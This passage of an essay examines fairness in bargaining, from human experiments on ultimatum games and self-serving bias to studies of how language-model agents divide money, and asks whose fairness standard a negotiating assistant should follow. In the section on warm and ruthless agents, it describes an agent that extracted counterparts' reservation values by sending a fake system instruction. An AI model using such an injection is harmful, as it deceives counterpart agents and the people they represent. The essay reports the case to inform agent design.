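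Opening offers made the disagreement look larger than it was. Winners who made the first offer thought 66.7% was fair and asked for 71.6%. Losers who made the first offer thought the winner should get 61.1% and offered 52.4%. The average opening offers were about 19 points apart, but the two groups' fairness standards differed by less than 6 points. An assistant that treats a first demand as a statement of principle may think it faces a deep moral conflict when most of the gap is ordinary haggling.

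Gächter and Riedl also had 22 pairs judge what was fair before taking the quiz. These judgments were about the same on average, but they did not predict how individual students later bargained. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people become committed to a view of fairness once they know their own position. With only 22 pairs, they could also have missed a modest relationship. Still, a principle that the counterpart once endorsed in the abstract may be a poor guide to what they insist on now.

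### Why a deal may wait for the deadline

Most agreements in Vienna came in the last minute. The pairs who agreed then had fairness judgments 5.2 points apart on average, compared with 0.3 points for pairs who agreed earlier. Incompatible standards are one reason for waiting, but *Time-varying fairness concerns, delay, and disagreement in bargaining* (Karagözoğlu and Keskin, 2018) shows that delay is possible without them. In its model, the two sides take turns making offers and dislike accepting less than their fair share, but they care less about this as the deadline approaches.

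A two-day example with made-up numbers shows how this can cause delay. Both sides believe in equal shares, and neither minds getting more than half. On Monday, the user proposes how to divide $1,000. If the counterpart refuses, the counterpart makes a final offer on Tuesday, when $950 is left. Each dollar below a fair share feels as bad as losing another $4 on Monday, but only another 25 cents on Tuesday.

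The user's fair share on Tuesday is 475 dollars, but by then the user will accept as little as 95. That is 380 short of a fair share, which hurts as much as losing another 95, so the user is indifferent between that deal and no deal. The counterpart can therefore expect to keep 855 dollars on Tuesday and won't accept less on Monday. That would leave the user 145 dollars on Monday, which is 355 short of a fair share and feels as bad as losing another 1,420, so the user would rather wait. The two bargainers lose 50 dollars to delay, although both think an equal split is fair.

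The delay happens because the feeling fades, not because it is strong. If on Tuesday each dollar short of a fair share still felt as bad as losing another $4, the user would refuse anything below $380, and the counterpart could expect to keep only $570. The user could therefore offer $570 on Monday and keep $430. Falling $70 short of a fair share would hurt as much as losing another $280, but the user would still be better off than with no deal, so the two would agree at once.

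This fits the earlier result that compatible standards always leave room for a deal. On Monday, 500 each is an acceptable deal, but the counterpart has a reason to hold out for a better one.

There is little evidence that people's concern for fairness fades during bargaining. In the typing experiment, bargains that lasted many rounds typically ended in an equal split, and Birkeland and Tungodden suggest that fading concern may be the reason. But students who were tired of bargaining might also have settled on half each. An assistant can take from the model that an early refusal doesn't prove that the two standards clash. It should also be wary of a counterpart who talks about fairness while stalling, since waiting favors whoever makes the last offer.

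### Fairness that favors the person judging

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an older study by Messick and Sentis that closely resembles the dispute over the 1,000-dollar job. Participants imagined that they and someone else had worked on the same task, one for 7 hours and the other for 10. The person who worked 7 hours got 25 dollars, and participants said how much the other should get. Those who imagined working 10 hours said 35.24 dollars on average, and those who imagined working 7 said 30.29.

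Strictly proportional pay would be $35.71, so those who had worked longer came out almost exactly at the proportional split. Those who had worked less came out about halfway between proportional pay and equal pay. They still accepted that longer hours deserve more money, but gave this idea less weight when it favored someone else.

A messy set of facts leaves more room for this self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff would receive what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for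 accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. In the team's earlier experiments with similar material, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants.

The gap between the two guesses predicted which pairs would fail to settle. On average, the plaintiff's guess was 6,562 dollars higher than the defendant's among the 39 pairs who settled and 41,800 dollars higher among the 10 who didn't. Because the guesses were about what a judge would do, part of this disagreement was about facts rather than principles. A proportional standard also leaves room for factual bias, because people have to estimate who contributed what. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites a study in which married people overestimated their own shares of household tasks such as cooking and cleaning.

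To test whether the bias causes impasse, the team ran a 1995 experiment in which they told some students which side they were on before they read the file and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side while reading failed to settle more often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a difference in the same direction. They attributed it to students giving more weight to the legal arguments on their own side. They consider the replication successful, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect. The bias may therefore cause fewer impasses than the first experiments suggested.

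The bias also appears outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found it in contract negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

A bargainer's claim that fairness favors them is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. A claim against their own interest is more informative about what they believe. When a quiz loser volunteers that the winner deserves more, for example, it is hard to see what they would gain by lying.

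### What reduced impasse

Babcock and colleagues found a simple remedy. They told about half of their pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each student in those pairs to list theirs before bargaining. Only one of these 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35%). The average gap between the two guesses was 4,676 dollars, compared with 21,783 in the other pairs, and legal costs were about half as high. With so few pairs, the true size of the effect is uncertain.

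In the team's earlier work, merely telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An assistant that lectures a counterpart on self-serving bias will probably get the same reaction.

Giving both sides more information isn't a reliable remedy either. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, a laboratory experiment on bargaining over several issues, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2022) found that more information raised agreement rates when the surplus was small. When the surplus was large, more information could backfire, partly because it triggered conflicting ideas of fairness.

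In a second version of the typing experiment, Birkeland let either student hand the decision to a neutral third party at any point, at a cost of 5% to each side. The average number of rounds fell from 3.3 to 1.3, and the money lost fell from 8% to 3%. Students used the option in only 15 of 96 bargains, so most of the benefit came from having it available. First offers followed the number of words typed much more closely, and the other side refused 19% of them, down from 45%.

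Earlier experiments had found that arbitration more than doubled the rate of disputes. Birkeland points out that in one of the best known, pairs without an arbitrator lost everything if they missed the deadline, which gave them a much stronger reason to settle. The third parties in the typing experiment also all preferred dividing by words typed, the most popular standard among the bargainers. A neutral person whose standard nobody could guess might have helped less.

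An assistant may need the first remedy itself, because acting for someone else doesn't protect people from the bias. Stark and Milyavsky report that lawyers and law students who take a client's side tend to make self-serving judgments of what is fair. Before its first offer, the assistant could list the weaknesses in the user's case, such as hours spent fixing the user's own mistakes. In the experiment both sides made such a list, so an assistant that does it alone can't expect the same drop in impasses and might just end up asking for less.

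## How language models divide money and bargain

If nobody tells an assistant what counts as fair, it still has to propose a figure, and that figure depends on its language model. Developers train these models on large amounts of human text and then, usually, on people's ratings of their answers. Either stage could make a model tend to offer too much or too little. Experiments have found both tendencies, sometimes in the same model.

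### Offers without a fairness standard

Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the ultimatum game for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. Their prompts described the game and asked how much to offer and why, but didn't mention fairness. Other prompts asked for the lowest share that a responder should accept. They ran each version about 50 times, starting afresh each time. These are the averages across all versions:

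| Model | Offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 68% | 36% |

Only the larger Llama came close to the human average of just over 40%. GPT-5 mini gave close to the amount predicted for a player who cares only about money, while Mistral and the smaller Llama gave away more than even the whale hunters of Lamalera.

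None of the six models behaved as if it followed an equal-split rule, which would mean offering half and refusing anything much lower. The larger Llama offered 44% on average but would accept 10%, and Mistral required nearly half as a responder but offered 62% as a proposer. The money was also a windfall, so the answers can't show whether any of these models would give weight to the user's 70 hours.

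The size of the sum affected most of the models more than it affects people. Each tenfold increase lowered the smaller Llama's offer by 13 percentage points on average, the larger Llama's by 9, and Mistral's and DeepSeek's by about 5. Gemma's offer rose by 6 points, and GPT-5 mini's didn't change.

### Different offers for people and machines

Araujo and Uhlig also varied the players described in the prompt. The responder was either a person or another AI, and the model either played for itself or advised a person. No real person took part, but mentioning one made a large difference.

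DeepSeek offered a person about half, whether it played for itself or advised a user. When it advised a user who faced another AI, it recommended offering only about 10%. Four of the six models offered more to people than to AIs, while Gemma offered people much less than it offered AIs. The larger Llama's offers depended mostly on whose money it was. It offered another AI an average of 92% when it played for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person.

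GPT-5 mini's advice would worry a user most. When it played for itself against a person, it offered about 18% of the money. When it advised one person playing against another, it recommended offering about 4%, or 40 dollars out of 1,000. Students often refuse even 20%, so a user who followed this advice would probably end up with nothing.

Araujo and Uhlig estimate what such offers cost by assuming that people accept any share of at least 25% and refuse anything lower. A proposer can then earn at most 75% of the sum from a person. DeepSeek's offers of about half would cost a user 31% of that maximum. GPT-5 mini's advice would cost 92%, because nearly all its offers fall below the cut-off and earn nothing.

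An AI responder is assumed to reject any offer below the same model's stated minimum. Under this assumption, the larger Llama, playing for itself, loses 96% of the possible payoff because it gives nearly everything away. DeepSeek, advising a user, loses all of it because it recommends offering 10%, which is below its own stated minimum and is therefore rejected.

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models aim more to get an offer accepted than to earn as much as possible. That fits Mistral, which once recommended keeping 1 dollar and giving 9 to an AI to be sure of getting something, but not GPT-5 mini, which lost money by offering too little. The sharp cut-off exaggerates some losses, since an offer of 24% counts as worthless although many people would accept it.

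The models' stated reasons are a poor guide to the rule behind their offers. Many answers used the language of fairness even as the recommended split moved away from half when the stakes or the opponent changed. Some described giving most of the money away as a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own), which is wrong when the responder would accept less. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human ratings rewarded politeness and produced the very generous offers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the same models without that training.

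### What newer models do

Five of those six models are small enough to run on a laptop, so their results are weak evidence about the models companies now use as agents. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% in ultimatum games, about as much as people do, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

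The same difference appeared in the Nash demand game, where both sides simultaneously name a share and receive it only if the two demands don't exceed the total. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Modest demands are safe but can leave part of the total unclaimed. If two agents each demand 35%, nobody gets the remaining 30% in the standard version of the game.

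Affonso found much larger differences in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed sharply between versions, falling from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini and rising from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. But models that cooperated more did not demand less when bargaining, so a developer can't use a cooperation test to predict how much of the user's money an assistant will concede.

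Recent models' cooperation depends heavily on how their partner behaves. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The partner's expressed emotions had no significant effect overall. This pattern gives some protection against exploitation, although refusing to cooperate with an obvious extortionist is easier than recognizing a false claim about fairness.

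*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. The delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how costly waiting was.

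In those negotiations, knowing which company made a model helped predict who gained at whose expense more than knowing the model's general ability did. But the level of patience set in an agent's prompt affected the division of the surplus more than anything else the experiment varied. A prompt can therefore easily override a model's default, at least on patience. The same may be true of how models respond to low offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that several studies found models refuse such offers unless told to act as purely rational maximizers.

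Developers have released newer models since these experiments, so any of the percentages may be out of date. A developer who wants to know an assistant's default has to measure it in the version users will get, and again after each update.

### Dividing goods between other people

The possibility of refusal can affect a model's ultimatum offer, as it can a person's. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest way to divide goods between other people, who couldn't refuse. They took ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to human subjects in 2007 and put each one to each model 100 times.

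One of their examples shows how fairness standards lead to different divisions when people value the same goods differently. Suppose Ann values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Division | Ann's value | Ben's value | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the third good, Ben the first, and nobody the second | 35 | 35 | Exact equality |
| Ann gets the first good, Ben the other two | 45 | 65 | The best outcome for whoever gets less |
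| Ann gets the first and third goods, Ben the second | 80 | 40 | The largest total |

An equal division here requires throwing away a good that both people would like. The human subjects still often chose the division with the smallest gap between people, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. When a problem included money, people often used it to make the division more equal, and GPT-4o was the only model that did the same.

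When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one. Without the menu, they may have failed to produce equal divisions partly because they couldn't work them out, and models that reason better might produce them without one. An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by first calculating the deals that several fairness standards recommend, then choosing between them.

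They also found that all four models' choices shifted when the prompt made the model one of the people receiving goods, while human subjects showed no significant change. A model that divides goods sensibly as an outsider may therefore divide them differently once it has a stake. This finding matters more for an assistant than the previous one, because an assistant always acts for one side.

### Generous trades between models

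In a trading game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), swapping equal numbers of chips can give players unequal gains. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for each of the other colors, from 10 cents to a dollar. Players take turns offering chips of one color for chips of another, and they keep whatever value they gain.

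Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player trades five blue chips for five green ones, the first player gains $1.50 and the second gains $2.00. If the first player trades five blue chips for only two green ones, the first player gains nothing and the second gains $3.50. Both trades create a surplus of $3.50, but the second trade gives all of it to one player.

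Qian and colleagues ran the game with 216 people, then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents. They also wrote a Bayesian agent, a program that lists what the other players' chips might be worth to them. It drops the values that each reply rules out and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the version with three colors, people captured 59% of the largest possible surplus and GPT-4o captured 62%. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45% and the Bayesian agents captured 74 to 80%. Prompting the language models to draft several trades and choose the best made no substantial difference.

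People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People mostly offered about as many chips as they requested. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and proposed trades that would lose them money more often than people did. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents requested more chips than they offered, and the other players frequently refused.

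Players can't see what a chip is worth to anyone else, so swapping equal numbers of chips is close to an equal split that they can check. Such a swap may also just be easy to work out. The models' generosity also hurt them in later trades, because they gave up chips early and then couldn't accept better offers.

The experiment never put people and models in the same group. Generous trades did little harm when everyone in a group made them, but a user whose assistant gave away five chips for one would do badly against a Bayesian agent. Qian and colleagues warn that people who learn to expect such concessions may start asking for more. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may trade less generously.

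### Bargaining in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

A model's offer may also depend on the language it is using. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games, each between two of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every pair played in both roles, 30 times in each language.

They used three games: an ultimatum game over about 100 units, with a conversation that could run for several turns; a game in which a buyer and a seller haggled over a price; and a game in which two players exchanged resources, such as 25 of one item and 5 of another. In the Indian-language games, they prompted each model to speak and bargain only in the game's language and to "negotiate accordingly". The English games had no such instruction.

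| Outcome | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: first offer | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0* | 43.2 |
| Ultimatum: offers accepted | 93% | 88% | 87%* | 84%* |
| Ultimatum: responder's payoff | 36.3 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| Sale: seller's gain | 7.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Sale: rounds of bargaining | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4* | 3.3 |
| Exchange: items traded | 16.1 | 18.7* | 18.6* | 18.8* |
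| Exchange: first player's payoff | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 29.4 |

(An asterisk marks a difference from English that is unlikely to be chance, after a correction for making many comparisons.)

Language affected how the models bargained much more than what they ended up with. No player's average payoff differed reliably from English in any of the three games. Ultimatum conversations ran about half a turn longer in all three Indian languages than in English. The extra trading in the exchange game created no value, because payoffs count items and the two players' payoffs add up to 60 in every language, though Sinha and colleagues see it as a sign of richer exploration.

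Some of these differences may come from the instructions rather than the language. Telling a model to bargain in a certain language and "negotiate accordingly" might encourage it to haggle in any language, and the English games had no matching instruction. The longer ultimatum conversations and the extra trading fit this explanation, because the three Indian languages all differed from English by about the same amount and didn't differ reliably from each other. Acceptance rates didn't differ reliably between the three either.

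The first offers are better evidence of a language effect. The three Indian languages had the same instruction, but offers averaged 38 in Punjabi, 43 in Gujarati and 45 in Hindi. Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with two rewordings of the instruction and with a version written in each language's own script. Punjabi offers were again the lowest, at 37 to 41, against 41 to 46 for the other languages. Something about bargaining in Punjabi seems to lower these models' offers.

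This doesn't show that Punjabi speakers have a norm of offering less. No Punjabi speakers took part, and Sinha and colleagues say their results are not evidence about real people or cultures. The models may have learned a stereotype, or may just have been trained on less Punjabi text. Most of them often explained their offers in English even when they were supposed to be bargaining in another language. To test for a norm, researchers would need to have people play the same game, ideally bilingual people randomly assigned to one of their two languages.

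The choice of model mattered more than the language. When selling in English, GPT-4o gained about 19 to 20 points over its minimum price, while GPT-3.5 gained less than one. All four models are now old, and Sinha and colleagues didn't test whether newer ones behave the same way.

For the 1,000-dollar job, the Punjabi effect would change the opening offer by about 50 dollars. An assistant that opened lower because its counterpart wrote in Punjabi would be treating that person worse for no reason either side could defend. A developer can check for this by running the same negotiation in several languages and comparing the offers.

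### Warm and ruthless agents

The largest experiment on negotiating agents varied the agents' manner but not their fairness standard. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for agents that then played 180,098 negotiations against each other. In the final round, the agents bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came mainly from the instructions.

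Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendly and attentive to the other side) and dominance (firm and pushing for one's own interests). Warm agents earned more for themselves than cold ones, created more joint value and left a better impression.

This was because they reached more deals. Agents that failed to agree earned nothing in the chair sale and only 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the other two negotiations. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents had earned fewer points and dominant agents had earned more. Dominant agents lost part of that advantage because they more often failed to reach a deal.

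For example, a hypothetical agent that closes 90% of its negotiations at an average gain of $480 earns an average of $432 per negotiation. One that closes 70% at $560 earns only $392, although its average gain per deal is higher.

An assistant can be warm without being generous. It can thank the counterpart, ask about the 30 hours and still propose 700 for the user. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0", told to build rapport above all and then use what it had learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, struggled because other agents kept walking away.

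These are correlations, because the competitors chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The results also describe GPT-4o-mini negotiating with itself, and a different model might respond less to warmth. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with rudeness.

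A friendly manner also doesn't protect an agent from tricks. One of the agents that claimed the most value sent its counterparts a fake system instruction, which asked them to list their offers from opening to final and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answers. Many people would recognize this as a trick, but it worked on agents that follow instructions. An assistant that reveals its user's reservation value loses most of its bargaining power, whatever fairness standard it uses.

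### Expecting people to behave too well

Before making an offer, an assistant has to estimate what the counterpart will accept, and its training may distort that estimate too. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned model from the same developer, trained further to give answers people approve of. Companies normally build assistants on aligned models.

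Shapira and colleagues used records of games in which people made 10,050 decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed split. They showed each model the conversation up to a decision, measured the probability it gave to each possible choice, and checked how closely these probabilities matched what people did.

In bargaining over a sum of money, the base model predicted better than the aligned model in 75 pairs and worse in 4. In haggling over a price, it predicted better in 25 pairs and worse in 1. Changing the prompt barely helped the aligned models. Base models still predicted better in at least 92% of comparisons when the models were asked what a human would do or told to be selfish.

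Aligned models did better where there was no history to consider. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once. Even in the bargaining game, they predicted the first round better, by 61 pairs to 32, but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues argue that aligned models predict the behavior people approve of, which is a reasonable guide to a first response but leaves out the bluffing and retaliation that come later.

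The people in these bargaining games were not told that they were playing against language models. All 120 pairs were open models, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. Still, the pattern suggests that if an assistant expects the counterpart to accept 400 dollars, that guess is more reliable for the opening offer than after two refusals, when the assistant should give more weight to the counterpart's replies.

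## Whose standard the assistant should represent

A developer who has measured how much an assistant gives away by default can change that amount, but then has to decide what the assistant should aim for instead. If the user thinks pay should depend on hours worked and the counterpart thinks it should be split equally, the assistant could act on the user's standard, the counterpart's, its own, or none.

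### Advocate, fair dealer, delegate

An advocate gets the user as much money as it honestly and legally can. A fair dealer does the same but limits how much it will take from the counterpart. A delegate applies the fairness standard the user has chosen, even when the user could get more by dropping it.

To see where they differ on the 1,000-dollar job, suppose the assistant knows the least the counterpart would accept and can close a deal at exactly that figure. The fair dealer also needs a limit. Suppose it never takes more than the user would get under the most favorable of the common standards, which is the 700 dollars from pay by hours. The user then gets:

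| Situation | Advocate | Fair dealer | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart won't take less than 400; user believes in pay by hours | 600 | 600 | Nothing (demands 700) |
| Counterpart would take 200; user believes in pay by hours | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Counterpart would take 200; user believes in equal shares | 800 | 700 | 500 |

The best argument for the advocate is that the counterpart can protect itself by refusing, while the user relies on the assistant for protection. An assistant that quietly holds back for the other side's benefit is cheating its user. An advocate can still consider the counterpart's idea of fairness, but only to predict what the counterpart will accept. In the first row, it settles for 600 because the counterpart would reject a worse offer as unfair.

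The problem arises in the second row if the counterpart would take 200 dollars only because their rent is due tomorrow. The advocate then leaves them with less than 7 dollars an hour while the user earns more than 11, which none of the common standards supports. The counterpart can refuse, but that right gives little protection to someone who needs the money by tomorrow. An assistant with millions of users would do this to every counterpart who was short of money.

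The fair dealer stops at 700, which costs the user 100 dollars. Many users would stop there too if they were bargaining with a colleague face to face, and an assistant shouldn't behave worse than the person it represents. But somebody has to choose the limit. A developer who thinks fairness means equal shares would set it at 500, and the assistant would then side with the counterpart in the dispute the user brought to it. Using the common standard most favorable to the user avoids this, though the developer still has to decide which standards are common enough to count. If the limit also depends on the counterpart's needs, the assistant usually has to learn about them from the counterpart, who has a reason to exaggerate.

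The delegate leaves the choice to the user, whose money and working relationships are at stake. Even classmates at one business school split among three standards, so no developer can claim that the one they picked is neutral. The third row is the clearest case for the delegate, because a user who believes in equal shares and comes away with 800 dollars has gained 300 dollars that they think belong to someone else.

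A delegate can also fail its user badly by insisting on 700 when 600 was available, as the first row shows. And the user may not really hold the standard they name. Someone who picks pay by hours for one job and equal shares for the next, depending on which pays them more, is using the delegate to exploit others. Delegation might even encourage this. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites earlier work for the idea that people use machines to deflect blame for an unfavorable offer.

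The delegate still looks like the best starting point, because its two failures have fairly direct remedies. The user can say in advance how far the assistant may move from the chosen standard, so the deal at 600 is not lost. The assistant can also have some duties to the counterpart that the user cannot override, most obviously honesty. It is harder to settle whether a cap on what the assistant takes should be another.

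### What the developers' documents ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, uses negotiation as an example. In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from its principals: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. The other party in a negotiation isn't a principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards that party but should not represent its interests.

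Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and Anthropic applies this to white lies and to statements that are technically true but meant to mislead. Claude may still withhold information, so it can decline to tell the counterpart that the user would accept 550 dollars, but it can't invent another client who has offered the user 400. That lie would gain the user 200 dollars if the two sides settled on the deal with the largest product of gains.

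"Considerate" is much vaguer. It could mean stopping at 700 when the counterpart's rent is due, or taking the 800 politely. Most of the constitution's guidance on this point would suit an honest advocate, and it contains no rule for dividing a surplus.

In the February 2025 edition of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks an assistant that deals with other people on a user's behalf to be considerate of them, to weigh the user's goals against harm to others, and to think about how others might judge the user for what it does. The last consideration gives a practical reason to stop at 700, since a user whose assistant pressed a colleague for the last 100 dollars may have to work with that colleague again. But that reason protects a counterpart only to the extent that someone would find out and mind.

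In the same edition, OpenAI describes honesty mainly as a duty to the user, and as a default that doesn't rule out lying to outsiders at the user's direction. Its separate rules against helping with illegal acts would still cover outright fraud. A counterpart facing an assistant built on that edition therefore had a weaker written assurance of honesty than one facing Claude.

Both companies also tell their models to treat instructions from outside parties as information, not commands. If a model follows this reliably, a counterpart can't extract the user's reservation value by sending a fake system message.

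### What lawyers owe the other side

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how agents should bargain for people. According to a summary in 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), two people who knew the company's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers protect a client's interests while caring about a fair result. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, frames the question as how to defend a client without crushing the other side. The agents would bargain over matters such as prices, customer-service disputes and pay.

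One source told the newspaper that Anthropic was working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. The company was weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how to make it suspicious of other agents without making it paranoid. Another source said Anthropic had explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) compares this document to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment, and the story does not include its answers to these questions.

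Lawyers' written rules answer some of these questions better than others. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which US states have based their own, let the client decide the aims of the case and whether to settle. This makes the lawyer partly a delegate. The lawyer must tell the client about any offer unless the client has already said whether such an offer would be acceptable, or has authorized the lawyer to decide. This rule is a workable model for how often an assistant should check in with the person it represents.

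Lawyers owe the other side much less. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to them, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help them. The official comments say that people don't ordinarily take certain negotiating statements, including those about what a party would settle for, as claims of fact. So a lawyer whose client would accept 550 dollars can usually say "my client won't go below 650" without breaking the rule, although Claude should not make the same false statement under Anthropic's constitution.

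These rules don't require a lawyer to reach a fair deal. A lawyer may tell a client that taking 800 dollars from someone who is desperate would be wrong, and may withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. Lawyers probably avoid taking full advantage of the other side mostly because they have conversations like that with clients and need to deal with the same opponents again. An assistant can have the same conversation with its user, but it doesn't have the same kind of personal reputation to lose.

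A law firm normally can't act for both sides of a negotiation unless both agree. AI companies already do something similar to acting for both sides, since separate copies of one developer's model may represent the buyer and the seller. If that model is biased towards equal shares, the bias would affect both sides, and neither copy would be likely to object.

### What people think a model may do for them

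Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate various choices were when a person made them and when a language model made them for that person. They paid participants a bonus for matching the most common answer, a standard way of measuring social norms. The results therefore show what people think others approve of, which may differ from what they approve of themselves.

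In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every whole-pound way of dividing 10 pounds in a dictator game. They rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice, whether a person or a model made it. But they rated the model's choice as less appropriate than a person's for eight of the eleven splits, including the equal one. The penalty was small. The largest gap, for giving the other person 4 pounds, was about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly a third of the distance between "somewhat" and "very" appropriate.

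In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to refuse offers in an ultimatum game. This time, participants considered a model's refusal of a person's offer about as appropriate as a person's refusal. They also thought it about equally appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model or a person. Oddly, they thought it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer from a model than from a person. They may have suspected a catch, or thought that refusing a model's offer wouldn't insult anyone.

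People seem to let a model turn down a bad deal for its user, but not take more than the user could. This fits the fair dealer better than the advocate. An advocate also has a selfish reason to be careful. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment in which people raised the minimum they would accept when a model made the offer, so an assistant that relies on data about offers between people may open too low.

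But the money in both experiments was a windfall, so participants' preference for an equal split is no reason for an assistant to drop a claim its user has earned.

### Two office markets run by Claude

Whether a considerate assistant costs its user much money is partly an empirical question, and Anthropic has run two small markets that provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first, in which 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Each person's Claude agent then had 100 dollars to spend and bargained on the company's chat system without consulting its user again.

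Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and employees exchanged real goods based on the deals from one run. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

Opus, the stronger model, got about $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

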